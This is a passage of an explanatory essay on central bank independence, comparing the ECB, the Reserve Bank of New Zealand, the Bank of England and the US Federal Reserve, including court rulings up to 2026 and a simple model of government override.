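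Kathleen McNamara, a political scientist, raised a different doubt in her chapter "Rational Fictions" in *The politics of delegation*. She asked why so many governments made their central banks independent within a few years, even though their economies were very different and the evidence for doing so was rather inconclusive. She argued that they were imitating each other. Independence had become a sign of a modern, responsible state, and governments adopted it to look credible to investors and other governments.

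The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* presents data in which no country had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, on a demanding scale, and 28 had one by 2003. Reforms tended to bring countries closer to their regional neighbours and often came with a loan from the International Monetary Fund. The number of countries with independent central banks is therefore weak evidence that each of them needed one, although this does not show that independence fails to work, since governments can copy a good idea.

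The evidence makes it likely that independence helps to lower inflation, though by less than the early charts suggested. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a law can create a commitment in a society that does not want one.

### A mandate written into a treaty

The governments that planned the euro modelled the European Central Bank (ECB) on the Bundesbank but gave the new bank far stronger legal protection. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 makes price stability the ECB's primary objective. The bank must also support the European Union's general economic policies, as long as this does not endanger price stability. Governments may not give it instructions, and it may not lend to them or buy bonds directly from them.

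Germany had to change its law to comply with the new European rules. According to the Bundesbank's monthly report (1998), the change ended the government's right to delay the bank's decisions and raised the minimum term for its senior officials from two years to five.

| Political control | Bundesbank under the 1957 Act | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing officials | Federal government nominates the directorate, the states nominate the regional presidents | National leaders appoint the six-member executive board by qualified majority, each euro country appoints its own governor |
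| Delaying a decision | Federal government, for up to two weeks | No government |
| Rewriting the mandate | Simple majority in parliament | All 27 member states, with ratification in each |

Many people consider the ECB's authority the hardest of any central bank's to revoke, for the reason shown in the last row. Even countries that do not use the euro can block a change to the mandate. A government elected on a promise to give employment equal weight would have to persuade every other member state. Members of the executive board are also difficult to remove, because only the EU's Court of Justice can do it, and only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job.

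The treaty does not define price stability, however, so the ECB chose its own definition, which for many years was inflation below, but close to, 2 per cent. It therefore has more freedom over its goal than Tucker would allow, and legislators can hardly correct its mandate. The usual defence of such strong entrenchment is that a currency shared by many countries needs it, since each government would be tempted to use the bank for its own benefit. The euro crisis tested how narrow the mandate was.

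### From "whatever it takes" to Karlsruhe

In 2012 investors were demanding very high interest from Spain and Italy, partly because they feared that the euro would break up. Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, promised in July to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a programme under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's shorter-term bonds if that country accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. Borrowing costs fell, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under OMT.

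The dispute was about whether the ECB's programme to buy government bonds was monetary policy. The ECB argued that fear of a euro break-up was preventing its interest rates from reaching borrowers in the affected countries. Jens Weidmann, then president of the Bundesbank, opposed the programme because he thought it came too close to financing governments with newly created money. The ECB would buy the bonds from investors, which the treaty permits, but if investors know that the ECB will buy a bond from them, the government benefits almost as much as if it had sold the bond directly to the ECB.

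A group of Germans challenged the ECB's bond-buying programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), in the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. They could not sue the ECB there, so they argued that their own government and parliament had failed to stop a European body from taking powers that Germany had never transferred to it. In 2014 the German court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first time. In its *Gauweiler* judgment of 2015, the Court of Justice upheld OMT but relied on safeguards, including a ban on announcing purchases in advance and a waiting period between a bond's issue and its purchase by the central bank. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

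The ECB launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) in March 2015 to raise inflation, which was close to zero, and by November 2019 it held €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme. The Court of Justice upheld the PSPP in December 2018. On 5 May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling, by a vote that Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court questions proportionality of quantitative easing* gives as seven to one.

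The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning, as summarised in its *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), was based on proportionality, the principle that a public body may not do more than its aim justifies. Member states gave the ECB power over monetary policy but kept economic policy for themselves, and large bond purchases affect both. The Court of Justice had looked only for "manifest" errors and had not weighed the economic effects. The German judges thought that such a lenient test would let the ECB gradually enlarge its own powers, because it could claim a monetary aim for almost any measure.

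The judges listed the effects they wanted weighed. The programme made borrowing cheaper for governments and moved risky bonds off the books of commercial banks. It reduced savers' income and affected tenants and property owners. Low interest rates also kept unviable companies in business. The judges added that the longer the programme ran, the greater the risk that the ECB could no longer end it without endangering the monetary union. A later ruling against the purchases could do little to undo their effects.

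The court held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the costs and benefits of the PSPP, but it did not hold that the programme was disproportionate. It also did not find that the programme was illegal financing of governments, since the ECB bought no more than a third of any bond issue and divided its purchases among countries by a fixed formula. The court demanded a new decision from the ECB's Governing Council with comprehensible reasons. If none came within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part and plan the sale of the bonds it already held.

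This conflicted with the Bundesbank's duty under European law to carry out the ECB's decisions. The ECB could not obey a national court without inviting courts in other member states to make their own demands, so it responded indirectly. In June 2020 the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its purchases and set out its reasoning in the published account of the meeting. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared that the ECB had met the court's requirement, and the Bundesbank went on buying.

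Some of the complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment more strictly, but it refused in 2021. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June over the challenge to EU law and closed them in December after the German government formally acknowledged the primacy of that law.

The judgment had many critics. *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a German law review article, objects that the judges never discussed whether EU law requires the ECB to include such a full weighing in its published reasons. A more general objection is that one country's court should not supervise a bank that also belongs to twenty other countries. Still, the court's demand was close to Majone's duty to give reasons, and the ECB could meet it without giving up any of its policy. The episode made the ECB explain itself more fully but did not make it easier for anyone to overrule the bank.

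### The ECB up to 2026

In 2021 the ECB finished a review of its strategy and adopted a symmetric inflation target of 2 per cent, meaning that it treats inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it. It kept the target after a further assessment in 2025. The Governing Council made both decisions without a vote in any parliament.

Soon after the first review, inflation rose far above the target and passed 10 per cent in late 2022. Many economists thought the ECB had reacted too slowly. The ECB then raised its deposit rate from −0.5 per cent to a record 4 per cent in just over a year, and began cutting it in June 2024, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). Inflation had fallen to 1.7 per cent by January 2026. The war in Iran then pushed up energy prices. After rate rises in June and September, inflation was 4 per cent in October and 3.7 per cent in November, according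 to The Business Times' *Eurozone inflation eases but December rate hike still likely*.

Independence was never meant to help a bank forecast a war or increase the gas supply, so it would be unfair to treat these figures as a failure of independence. But voters experience the price rise whatever caused it, so the bank's output legitimacy may still suffer.

The breadth of the mandate has become a bigger source of conflict. In 2022 the ECB began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. Defenders cite its duty to support the EU's general policies, while critics say elected politicians should make such choices about industry and the environment. Tucker's principle that central banks should not steer credit would count against the policy. Santi (2026), in *The ECB*, raises the underlying question of who can reopen a central bank's objectives when the bank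 is acting lawfully. Courts can check whether the ECB has stayed within its mandate, but only the member states together can decide that the mandate is wrong.

Government debt poses the same problem more urgently. In 2022 the ECB created the Transmission Protection Instrument, which lets it buy a country's bonds if that country's borrowing costs rise in a disorderly way that economic fundamentals do not explain. The ECB has never used it, according to The Irish Times' *ECB at critical point in advance of strategic reshuffle of key personnel* (2026). By autumn 2026 investors were speculating that France would need it. Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor, told the European Parliament in November that the instrument was not meant to deal with the fundamentals of any particular economy, according to ECO's *Lagarde despede-se do Parlamento Europeu e afasta compra de dívida do BCE* (2026).

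Bini Smaghi, in *The ECB Is Changing Leaders at the Worst Possible Time*, explains why this is harder than in 2012. Draghi's promise came just after a cut in interest rates, so calming the bond market and meeting the inflation target required the same kind of policy. In 2026 the ECB was raising rates to bring inflation down, and buying bonds could work against that. Buying may look like rescuing a government from its own budget, while refusing may help bring that government down. The treaty ranks the ECB's objectives but gives officials no way to distinguish a market panic from a justified loss of confidence.

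Governments cannot easily change the ECB's mandate, so they influence the bank mainly through appointments. In October 2026 Lagarde announced that she would leave in February 2027, almost nine months early. This allowed the current leaders to choose her successor before the French presidential election, which the far right might win. Some German economists welcomed the timing as protection for the bank. Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB was making itself dependent on election dates.

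In November the leaders chose Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of Spain's central bank. McHugh and McNeil (2026), in *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head as next European Central Bank*, report that analysts think he leans towards lower interest rates, and that one analyst thought many indebted governments would prefer such a president. He will have one vote on the Governing Council and an eight-year term that governments cannot renew.

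## New Zealand and the Bank of England: independence with goals set by government

In New Zealand and Britain, the government sets and publishes the inflation target, and the central bank chooses the interest rates to meet it. The banks therefore have instrument independence but not goal independence, as Tucker recommends. The ECB, by contrast, defines its own target. An ordinary act of parliament can change the New Zealand or British bank's mandate, whereas changing the ECB's takes the agreement of 27 countries. The two cases therefore test whether a promise can be credible when it is fairly easy to revoke.

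### New Zealand's contract with its governor

Inflation in New Zealand was above 10 per cent in most years between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. The Reserve Bank's board ran monetary policy largely on the finance minister's directions, according to *Time for Parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015), a paper on Croaking Cassandra, a former bank official's blog. A 1989 reform gave all the bank's powers to the governor personally and tied their use to a public agreement.

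The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made keeping prices stable the bank's primary function but set no numerical target. The finance minister had to agree numerical targets with each governor, publish them and lay them before parliament. David Caygill, the minister, and Don Brash, the governor, signed the first agreement in March 1990. It set a target of 0 to 2 per cent inflation by December 1992.

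The text in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) also listed the events that would reopen the target, including a change in sales tax, a large swing in export or import prices, and a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease. Higher wages and profit margins did not count. Unions and employers therefore knew before they bargained that the bank would not accommodate whatever they agreed, an assurance that a government in the time-inconsistency example cannot give.

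In New Zealand, for-cause removal included policy failure: the minister could have the governor removed for "inadequate" performance in meeting the targets. Someone still had to judge whether a missed target was the governor's fault. When inflation went above 2 per cent in the mid-1990s, the board reviewed Brash's performance and did not recommend his removal. No minister has dismissed a governor for missing the target.

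The Act also let the government order the bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to twelve months, and renew the order, but the minister had to publish it and lay it before parliament. The existing targets then lapsed, and the minister and governor had thirty days to agree new ones. The minister could also direct the bank to buy or sell foreign currency, which affects inflation through the exchange rate. To prevent the minister from using this power to avoid a public order, the Act let the governor refuse directions that conflicted with price stability. The minister could then insist only by issuing such an order.

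### A mandate that changes with elections

Governments of both main parties have since revised the goal.

| Year | Government | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Labour | First target, 0 to 2 per cent by December 1992 |
| Late 1990 | National | A year's delay, to December 1993 |
| 1996 | National and New Zealand First | A wider range, 0 to 3 per cent |
| 2002 | Labour-led | A range of 1 to 3 per cent, on average over the medium term |
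| 2018 | Labour-led | Employment as a second objective, and a committee in place of the governor alone |
| 2021 | Labour | A statement of government policy on house prices in the bank's instructions |
| 2023 | National-led | Price stability as the only objective again |

The middle of the target range doubled from 1 to 2 per cent in twelve years. This is some evidence that politicians loosen a goal they control, although 2 per cent was by then a normal target internationally. Since 2019 the minister has not needed the governor's agreement. Under the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, the minister issues a "remit", which may not contradict the objective in the statute.

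The employment objective caused the most argument. Nicola Willis, finance minister in the government that removed it, pointed out that inflation had been outside the target range for two and a half years, as Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation* reported. Her coalition partner ACT (2023) called the objective "mission creep" and said it had undermined the bank's credibility. New Zealand First had voted for the 2018 reform, according to Interest.co.nz's *Finance Minister Nicola Willis says flexible inflation target will be kept*, but belonged to the coalition that reversed it.

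There is little evidence that the employment goal caused the inflation. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) cited the Reserve Bank's finding that the two objectives had not conflicted. When inflation was high, employment was also above its sustainable level, so both goals called for higher interest rates. New Zealand's inflation peaked at 7.3 per cent in 2022, compared with more than 10 per cent in Britain and the euro area, where price stability ranks first.

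The Reserve Bank's credibility does not seem to have suffered much either. Forecasters in its surveys still expected long-run inflation of a little over 2 per cent, and actual inflation returned to the target range in 2024. But the bank never faced the hardest test of the double mandate, high inflation and high unemployment together, when it would have had to sacrifice one goal for the other.

The Treasury was more worried about frequent changes to the law. It advised the government to leave the Act alone and issue a new remit that ranked price stability first, because a stable statute supports confidence in the bank's independence. Ministers preferred to keep their election promise, and parliament changed the Act about two months after the vote, although Zingales had assumed that legislators would be too slow to do this. However, parliament could not change the objective without wage-setters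 and investors noticing.

### The British design

On 6 May 1997, within a week of Labour's election victory, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Until then the Chancellor had set them after monthly meetings with the governor. Brown said there was a growing perception that "short-term political considerations" had dominated these decisions, The Independent reported at the time.

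The Bank of England Act 1998 put the new arrangement into law. The Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Treasury defines price stability in writing at least once a year. Its first target was inflation of 2.5 per cent on an older price index, and since December 2003 the target has been 2 per cent on the consumer prices index.

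A committee of nine sets the rate by majority vote. According to the Bank of England's account of the Act, in 1998 it consisted of the governor, two deputy governors, two members appointed by the Bank and four outside experts appointed by the Chancellor. A Treasury official may attend and speak but not vote. The committee publishes its minutes with each member's vote. The governor can be outvoted, as Mervyn King was in August 2005, when the committee cut the rate by five votes to four.

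The government also chooses the governor and the deputies, so it picked seven of the original nine members. Parliament questions the nominees but cannot veto them, so the system lacks Tucker's "dual key". Most of the protection against a determined Chancellor comes from fixed terms and published votes.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the Monetary Policy Committee is doing about it and how long it expects the problem to last. The Chancellor publishes a reply. Under New Zealand's original design, the governor could be dismissed for missing the target, whereas the British governor only has to explain the miss.

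Britain also has an override, but it lets ministers dictate the interest rate itself, whereas New Zealand's replaces the bank's goal. From 1946 the Treasury could direct the Bank whenever it thought this necessary in the public interest. The 1998 Act removed monetary policy from that general power and created a narrower one, set out in the UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998). The Treasury may give directions on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must lay the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A Chancellor who only wants to change the Bank's goal does not need this power and can announce a new target.

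### What investors did in May 1997

Brown's announcement surprised investors, so economists could use it to estimate how independence changed expected inflation. The British government sells ordinary bonds and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields is roughly the inflation that investors expect over the life of the bonds. The economist Mark Spiegel found in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* that for the longest bonds this gap fell by 0.34 percentage points in one day and by 0.60 points over two weeks. If inflation were 0.6 points lower each year for twenty years, prices would end up about 11 per cent lower than investors had expected before the announcement.

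Another paper, *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, found that medium- and long-term interest rates fell by about half a percentage point. The fall was consistent with investors concluding that policymakers were now much more averse to missing the target.

These estimates are probably the cleanest evidence that granting independence changes expectations, because they do not depend on comparing countries with different histories. But Brown raised the short-term interest rate by a quarter of a point on the same day, which could have lowered expected inflation by itself. The yield gap also includes whatever investors pay for protection against uncertain inflation. And investors may have been learning as much about the new government as about the Bank, since a Labour Chancellor who gave up this power in his first week was evidently serious about inflation. Posen's objection to the cross-country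 studies therefore applies here too, because delegation and the dislike of inflation appeared together.

### Inflation at 11.1 per cent

For a long time the results were good. Consumer price inflation averaged 2 per cent over the Bank's first twenty-five years of independence, according to the Economics Observatory (2022), but AJ Bell's *The Bank of England's scorecard after 25 years of independence* calculated that almost a third of the readings were outside the range of 1 to 3 per cent. Even so, no governor had to write an open letter until April 2007.

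Inflation then reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, the highest for about forty years. Much of the rise came from energy and food prices, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine, and no interest rate could have prevented that. But in May 2021 the Bank had forecast a peak of about 2.5 per cent, and it went on buying government bonds until December that year.

The accountability rules made the miss very visible but did little to correct it sooner. The governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote repeatedly to successive Chancellors, who replied that they still supported the target. The published votes gave no warning, because every member voted to keep the rate at 0.1 per cent through September 2021. During her 2022 campaign to become prime minister, Liz Truss promised to review the Bank's mandate, but her government lasted only seven weeks and the target stayed the same. By 2023, more people in the Bank's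 survey were dissatisfied than satisfied with how it was doing its job.

In *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee supported keeping control of interest rates away from ministers. But it said that inadequate forecasting models and a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the Bank's errors, including the belief that high inflation would soon pass. It also thought that the Bank's powers had grown much faster than Parliament's scrutiny of them, creating a democratic deficit. The committee wanted the government to remove secondary matters such as climate policy from the Bank's remit, and Parliament to review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

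The Bank's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found out-of-date software and serious shortcomings in the main economic model, although other central banks had made forecasting errors of similar size. His twelve recommendations included putting less weight on a single central forecast, publishing alternative scenarios, and dropping the Bank's "fan charts", which used shaded bands to show how uncertain a forecast was.

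The Bank promised to act on all twelve recommendations. It has begun to rebuild its models and data systems, and in 2025 it made scenarios a larger part of its reports. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included each member's explanation of their vote, which makes it harder for members to avoid individual accountability by pointing to a consensus.

Bernanke was asked to review forecasting, so he did not judge whether the committee should have raised rates earlier. The Lords came closer to judging that, but they could only make recommendations. In Britain, the broad oversight that Tucker wants happened mainly after a large failure, but no one had to suspend the Bank's independence. Inflation was back at 2 per cent by May 2024, then rose again in 2025.

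### Why an open override can strengthen a promise

An override gives the government a way to break its commitment, but having to publish the override reduces what the government gains by using it. In the earlier example, 5 per cent inflation left the government 12.5 better off when it surprised the public and 12.5 worse off when the public expected it. A secret instruction to the central bank produces surprise inflation, at least until people find out. If the order is published, anyone who has not yet settled their wages can respond to it.

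Suppose that a share *s* of workers have already fixed their wages when the government publishes its order, and that the rest bargain afterwards and expect 5 per cent inflation. Average expected inflation is then 5(1 − *s*), and the government's loss is:

L = 12.5 − 5[5 − 5(1 − *s*)] = 12.5 − 25*s*

Keeping the promise of zero inflation gives a loss of 0, so the government gains from the override only if *s* is more than one half. If the order stays in force for a second year, when everyone has bargained again, that year adds another 12.5 to the loss. The total loss is then 25 − 25*s*, so the government never gains. A government that cares only about an election a few months away might still be tempted to use the override, and the promise then depends on voters punishing it for the open breach.

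New Zealand came close to testing the override in 2023, when one option before ministers was to use it to suspend the employment goal, which would have made the bank stricter about inflation. The Treasury advised against this because investors might conclude that governments could easily override the bank's objectives. If using the power to support price stability could worry investors, using it to create a boom before an election would presumably worry them more.

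An override also makes it clear who is responsible. When British mortgage rates rose sharply in October 2022, ministers said that the Bank set interest rates. *The government can set interest rates in the situation we are now* (2022), a post on the campaigning blog Tax Research UK, argued in reply that the Treasury could and should use its reserve power. Whether the circumstances were extreme enough is debatable, but leaving such a power unused is a decision for which voters can hold ministers to account. A government with no lawful way to intervene has more reason to pressure officials privately or to attack the bank's independence as a whole.

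Neither government has ever used its override over monetary policy, which limits the argument. That may mean that the power deters casual interference, or that it is too alarming to use even when a bank goes badly wrong. In the second case, the override would be too difficult to use by Majone's standard.

### What the publication rules missed

An override rule makes public only the kinds of pressure it covers. Adrian Orr, the governor of New Zealand's Reserve Bank, resigned suddenly on 5 March 2025, three years before his term ended. He gave no reason, and the board's chair, Neil Quigley, called it a personal decision.

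In June the bank said that a funding dispute had led to Orr's resignation. Central Banking's *RBNZ says funding dispute triggered Orr's resignation* reported that Willis and the board were willing to agree to a much smaller five-year budget than Orr thought necessary. Journalists and others had requested documents under the Official Information Act, the country's freedom of information law. The bank answered some of these requests late, and Quigley expressed regret for the delays in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *OIAs on Adrian Orr's resignation as Governor* (2025).

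More details came out in August, after the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, forced the bank to release more information. Tibshraeny reported in *'Lack of trust'* (2025) that Orr had already stepped aside on 27 February, the day the board sent him a letter listing its concerns. He agreed to resign if the board withdrew the letter. Quigley resigned the day after the Ombudsman completed his inquiry. The minister said in her statement that Quigley had chosen an appropriate time to hand over, but she told RNZ that she would have asked him to go if he had not offered (*Reserve Bank resignation*, 2025).

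New Zealand's rules on monetary policy are among the most open in the world. They require the bank to publish its remit, its reasons and a record of the committee's meetings. The public could not learn from these documents why the governor had left, because the dispute was about the budget and relations between the governor, the board and the minister. The information law did cover those matters, but disclosure took almost six months and required an outside official with the power to compel it. Former officials told O'Leary, in *RBNZ Leadership Woes Present Reform Opportunity*, that the resignation and its aftermath had reduced the bank's credibility.

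There is no sign that Willis was trying to influence interest rates. A minister who wanted to do so would have to publish an override order, but could weaken the central bank in private by negotiating a smaller budget. Tucker's rule against annual budgets guards against this. New Zealand's five-year funding agreements outlast its three-year parliaments, but the finance minister in office when an agreement expires still has considerable leverage over the bank.

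## The US Federal Reserve and the rulings of June 2026

An American president lacks the budgetary leverage that New Zealand's finance minister had over the central bank, because the Federal Reserve (the Fed) funds itself from its own income and sets its own budget. Presidents who want lower interest rates have therefore put pressure on the people who set them, and in August 2025 Donald Trump became the first to try to fire a member of the Fed's board, Lisa Cook. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep her in office for the time being. The same day, it voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to end protection from dismissal at another agency, with reasoning that applies to many others.

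### Independence by practice

Congress created the Fed in 1913. Commercial banks own its twelve regional banks, which operate under a board of seven governors in Washington. The president appoints the governors to fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent and may remove them only for cause. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years fills two seats unless a governor leaves early. The seven governors and five of the regional banks' presidents vote on interest rates.

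These rules gave the Fed little independence at first. The Treasury secretary chaired the board until the reforms of 1935. From 1942 the Fed held down the interest on government bonds so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply for the war, and it continued for years after the war ended. In January 1951, when the Korean War was pushing up prices, President Truman called the rate-setting committee to the White House. His staff then announced that its members had promised to keep supporting the bonds. They had not, and one governor, Marriner Eccles, gave the press the Fed's record of the meeting. In March the Treasury and the Fed issued a short joint statement, the Accord, which freed the Fed to set interest rates for its own purposes without any change in the law by Congress.

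Much the same law was in force twenty years later, when Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman he had appointed, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. White House tapes preserve some of the conversations. The Fed cut rates in late 1971 without Nixon having to fire anybody. He won the election, and inflation passed 12 per cent in 1974, although an oil shock and the end of price controls contributed.

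The economist Thomas Drechsel tried to measure what such pressure does in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He used archives to count presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton six. Most contacts are innocent, so his statistical model uses the Burns episode, where historians have good evidence of pressure, to separate pressure from ordinary business. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by roughly 7 to 8 per cent with no gain in output, which is the bad outcome in the time-inconsistency example. The estimate depends heavily on one president in an unusual decade, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

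In 1977 Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking them. Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, gave priority to stable prices. Short-term interest rates rose to about 20 per cent, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982. Inflation fell from more than 14 per cent in 1980 to below 4 per cent in 1983. Another chairman could have chosen a less severe policy under the same statute. Farmers drove their tractors to the Fed's headquarters in protest and a congressman tried to have Volcker impeached, but Ronald Reagan appointed him to a second term. From the 1990s presidents mostly stopped commenting on interest rates in public, until Donald Trump revived the practice in 2018.

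### Powers beyond interest rates

From 2008 the Fed did much more than set interest rates. It used an emergency power from the 1930s to rescue the insurer AIG. Its assets grew from under $1 trillion before the crisis to nearly $9 trillion in 2022. Congress gave it the power to supervise large financial companies that are not banks. In 2020, with Treasury money to absorb losses, it offered credit to big companies, states and cities.

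Tucker feared that a central bank that steps in whenever elected politicians fail to act would end up making their choices for them and lose the justification for its insulation from politics. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor whom Trump has since made chair, made a related criticism in a 2025 lecture. He supported independence in monetary policy but thought the Fed had damaged its standing by straying into other fields. The breadth of the Fed's powers also became a legal problem in 2026, because the justices who protected its independence did so on the ground that it conducts monetary policy.

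### The end of protection at the trade commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Under its statute, the president could remove its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision against President Roosevelt's firing of an FTC commissioner on similar grounds.

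Chief Justice John Roberts argued from the structure of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials use this power on his behalf. He can be responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. In Roberts's reading of the debates of the first Congress, its members also concluded in 1789 that the Constitution itself gives the president the power to dismiss them, which would mean that Congress cannot limit it.

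*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts thought the work was obviously executive despite these labels. An agency that carries out a law against private parties is using executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, enforces them through its own hearings, and sues companies for penalties that have run into billions of dollars.

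Most independent regulators do the same things. Courts at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to protect members of such boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), interpreted the new ruling as letting the president remove the heads of many other agencies at will. The president could presumably also remove the heads of a new regulator with power to fine AI companies. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Roberts left some questions open, including the status of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court and of bodies that exercise no executive power.

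Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented with two colleagues. She argued that the House in 1789 had decided only that the president could remove officials, and had not considered whether Congress could limit that power. She also relied on long practice, arguing that Congress had built dozens of agencies on the understanding that they would be independent. Roberts replied that repetition cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years.

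### The democratic case for presidential control

Roberts also argued that in a democracy, people need to know whom to blame and whom to fire when officials use power badly. Voters can remove a president who keeps a bad trade commissioner, though they cannot dismiss the commissioner themselves. He added that an agency insulated from the president is still exposed to politics, because its officials become more dependent on Congress.

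Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, attacked the idea of neutral expertise. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close connections to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch thought Humphrey owed the post more to party loyalty than to technical skill. He also thought that even real experts almost always have to trade one value against another when they make policy. Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, recalled that Woodrow Wilson, who signed the laws creating the Fed and the FTC, complained that Americans did "too much by vote" and had a low opinion of voters.

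Majone and Tucker would accept much of this argument, but they would have legislators define the agency's task more narrowly, whereas the Court has put the agency under the president's control. Presidential elections give voters only imprecise control over the agency, since few people choose a president for his policy on mergers. The argument also assumes that voters gain whenever their representative can redirect an official, but in the time-inconsistency example that power makes everyone worse off.

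A further difficulty is that elected politicians wrote the limits on removal. Congress chose to make the FTC's commissioners hard to dismiss, and after *Slaughter* no Congress may make that choice for an agency of this kind. Gorsuch himself saw a danger in the result. He asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies such wide powers to make rules and decide cases if it had known that presidents would come to control them.

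### Why the Fed kept its protection

Joe Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Fed's board in 2022, and her present term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get cheaper loans. Within half an hour Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he announced that he had fired her. Cook denied the accusation and sued. A district judge ordered the Fed to let her stay during the case, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

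The administration accepted that the for-cause rule was constitutional, but its lawyers offered three readings that would have left little of it. Under the first, only the president could judge whether he had cause. Under the second, courts could review his decision, but any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would count as cause. Under the third, a court that found a dismissal unlawful could perhaps award back pay later, but could not keep the governor in office during the case. Roberts, who also wrote this majority opinion, answered that any one of these readings would make governors at-will employees.

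The majority decided the application on a narrow point of procedure. In two decisions shortly before the Fed's creation, the Supreme Court had stated that an official with a fixed term was entitled to notice and a hearing before removal, and Roberts presumed that Congress had legislated with this rule in mind. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence and a way to respond by a set deadline. A full trial was unnecessary and an exchange of documents might be enough, but a post on social media was not.

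Roberts still had to explain how the Fed could be independent after *Slaughter*, and he did so with history. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that it realised it would have to "tie its own hands". It gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second (1816) followed the same model, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage confidence in a national bank. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted monetary policy free from political interference, and that the Fed preserves this principle under modern conditions.

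The argument for credible commitment thus became part of American constitutional law, but only for monetary policy. Roberts did not dwell on the fact that the early banks in this precedent had twenty-year charters. Congress let the first bank's charter expire. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second and then won re-election. The independence that the founders approved therefore needed new political consent every twenty years. The Fed's regional banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress removed the limit in 1927.

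### Is the exception sound?

Of the four dissenters in *Cook*, only Thomas thought the Fed's independence unconstitutional. He argued that the early banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort, and Hamilton had defended the First Bank by arguing that it would manage only its own property. The Fed's board, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Thomas added that the Fed's designers had not seen themselves as following an American tradition. Paul Warburg, whom he calls its architect, admired the German Reichsbank and ridiculed American banking as centuries out of date.

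Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in the FTC case, saw a serious tension between the two rulings. She asked how history could support an exception if everyone who carries out the law against private parties must answer to the president. She objected that the majority had settled the question in a few paragraphs, although the administration had not raised it and neither side had briefed it, but she did not say that the Fed's protection was invalid. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, also wanted to leave the question for another case.

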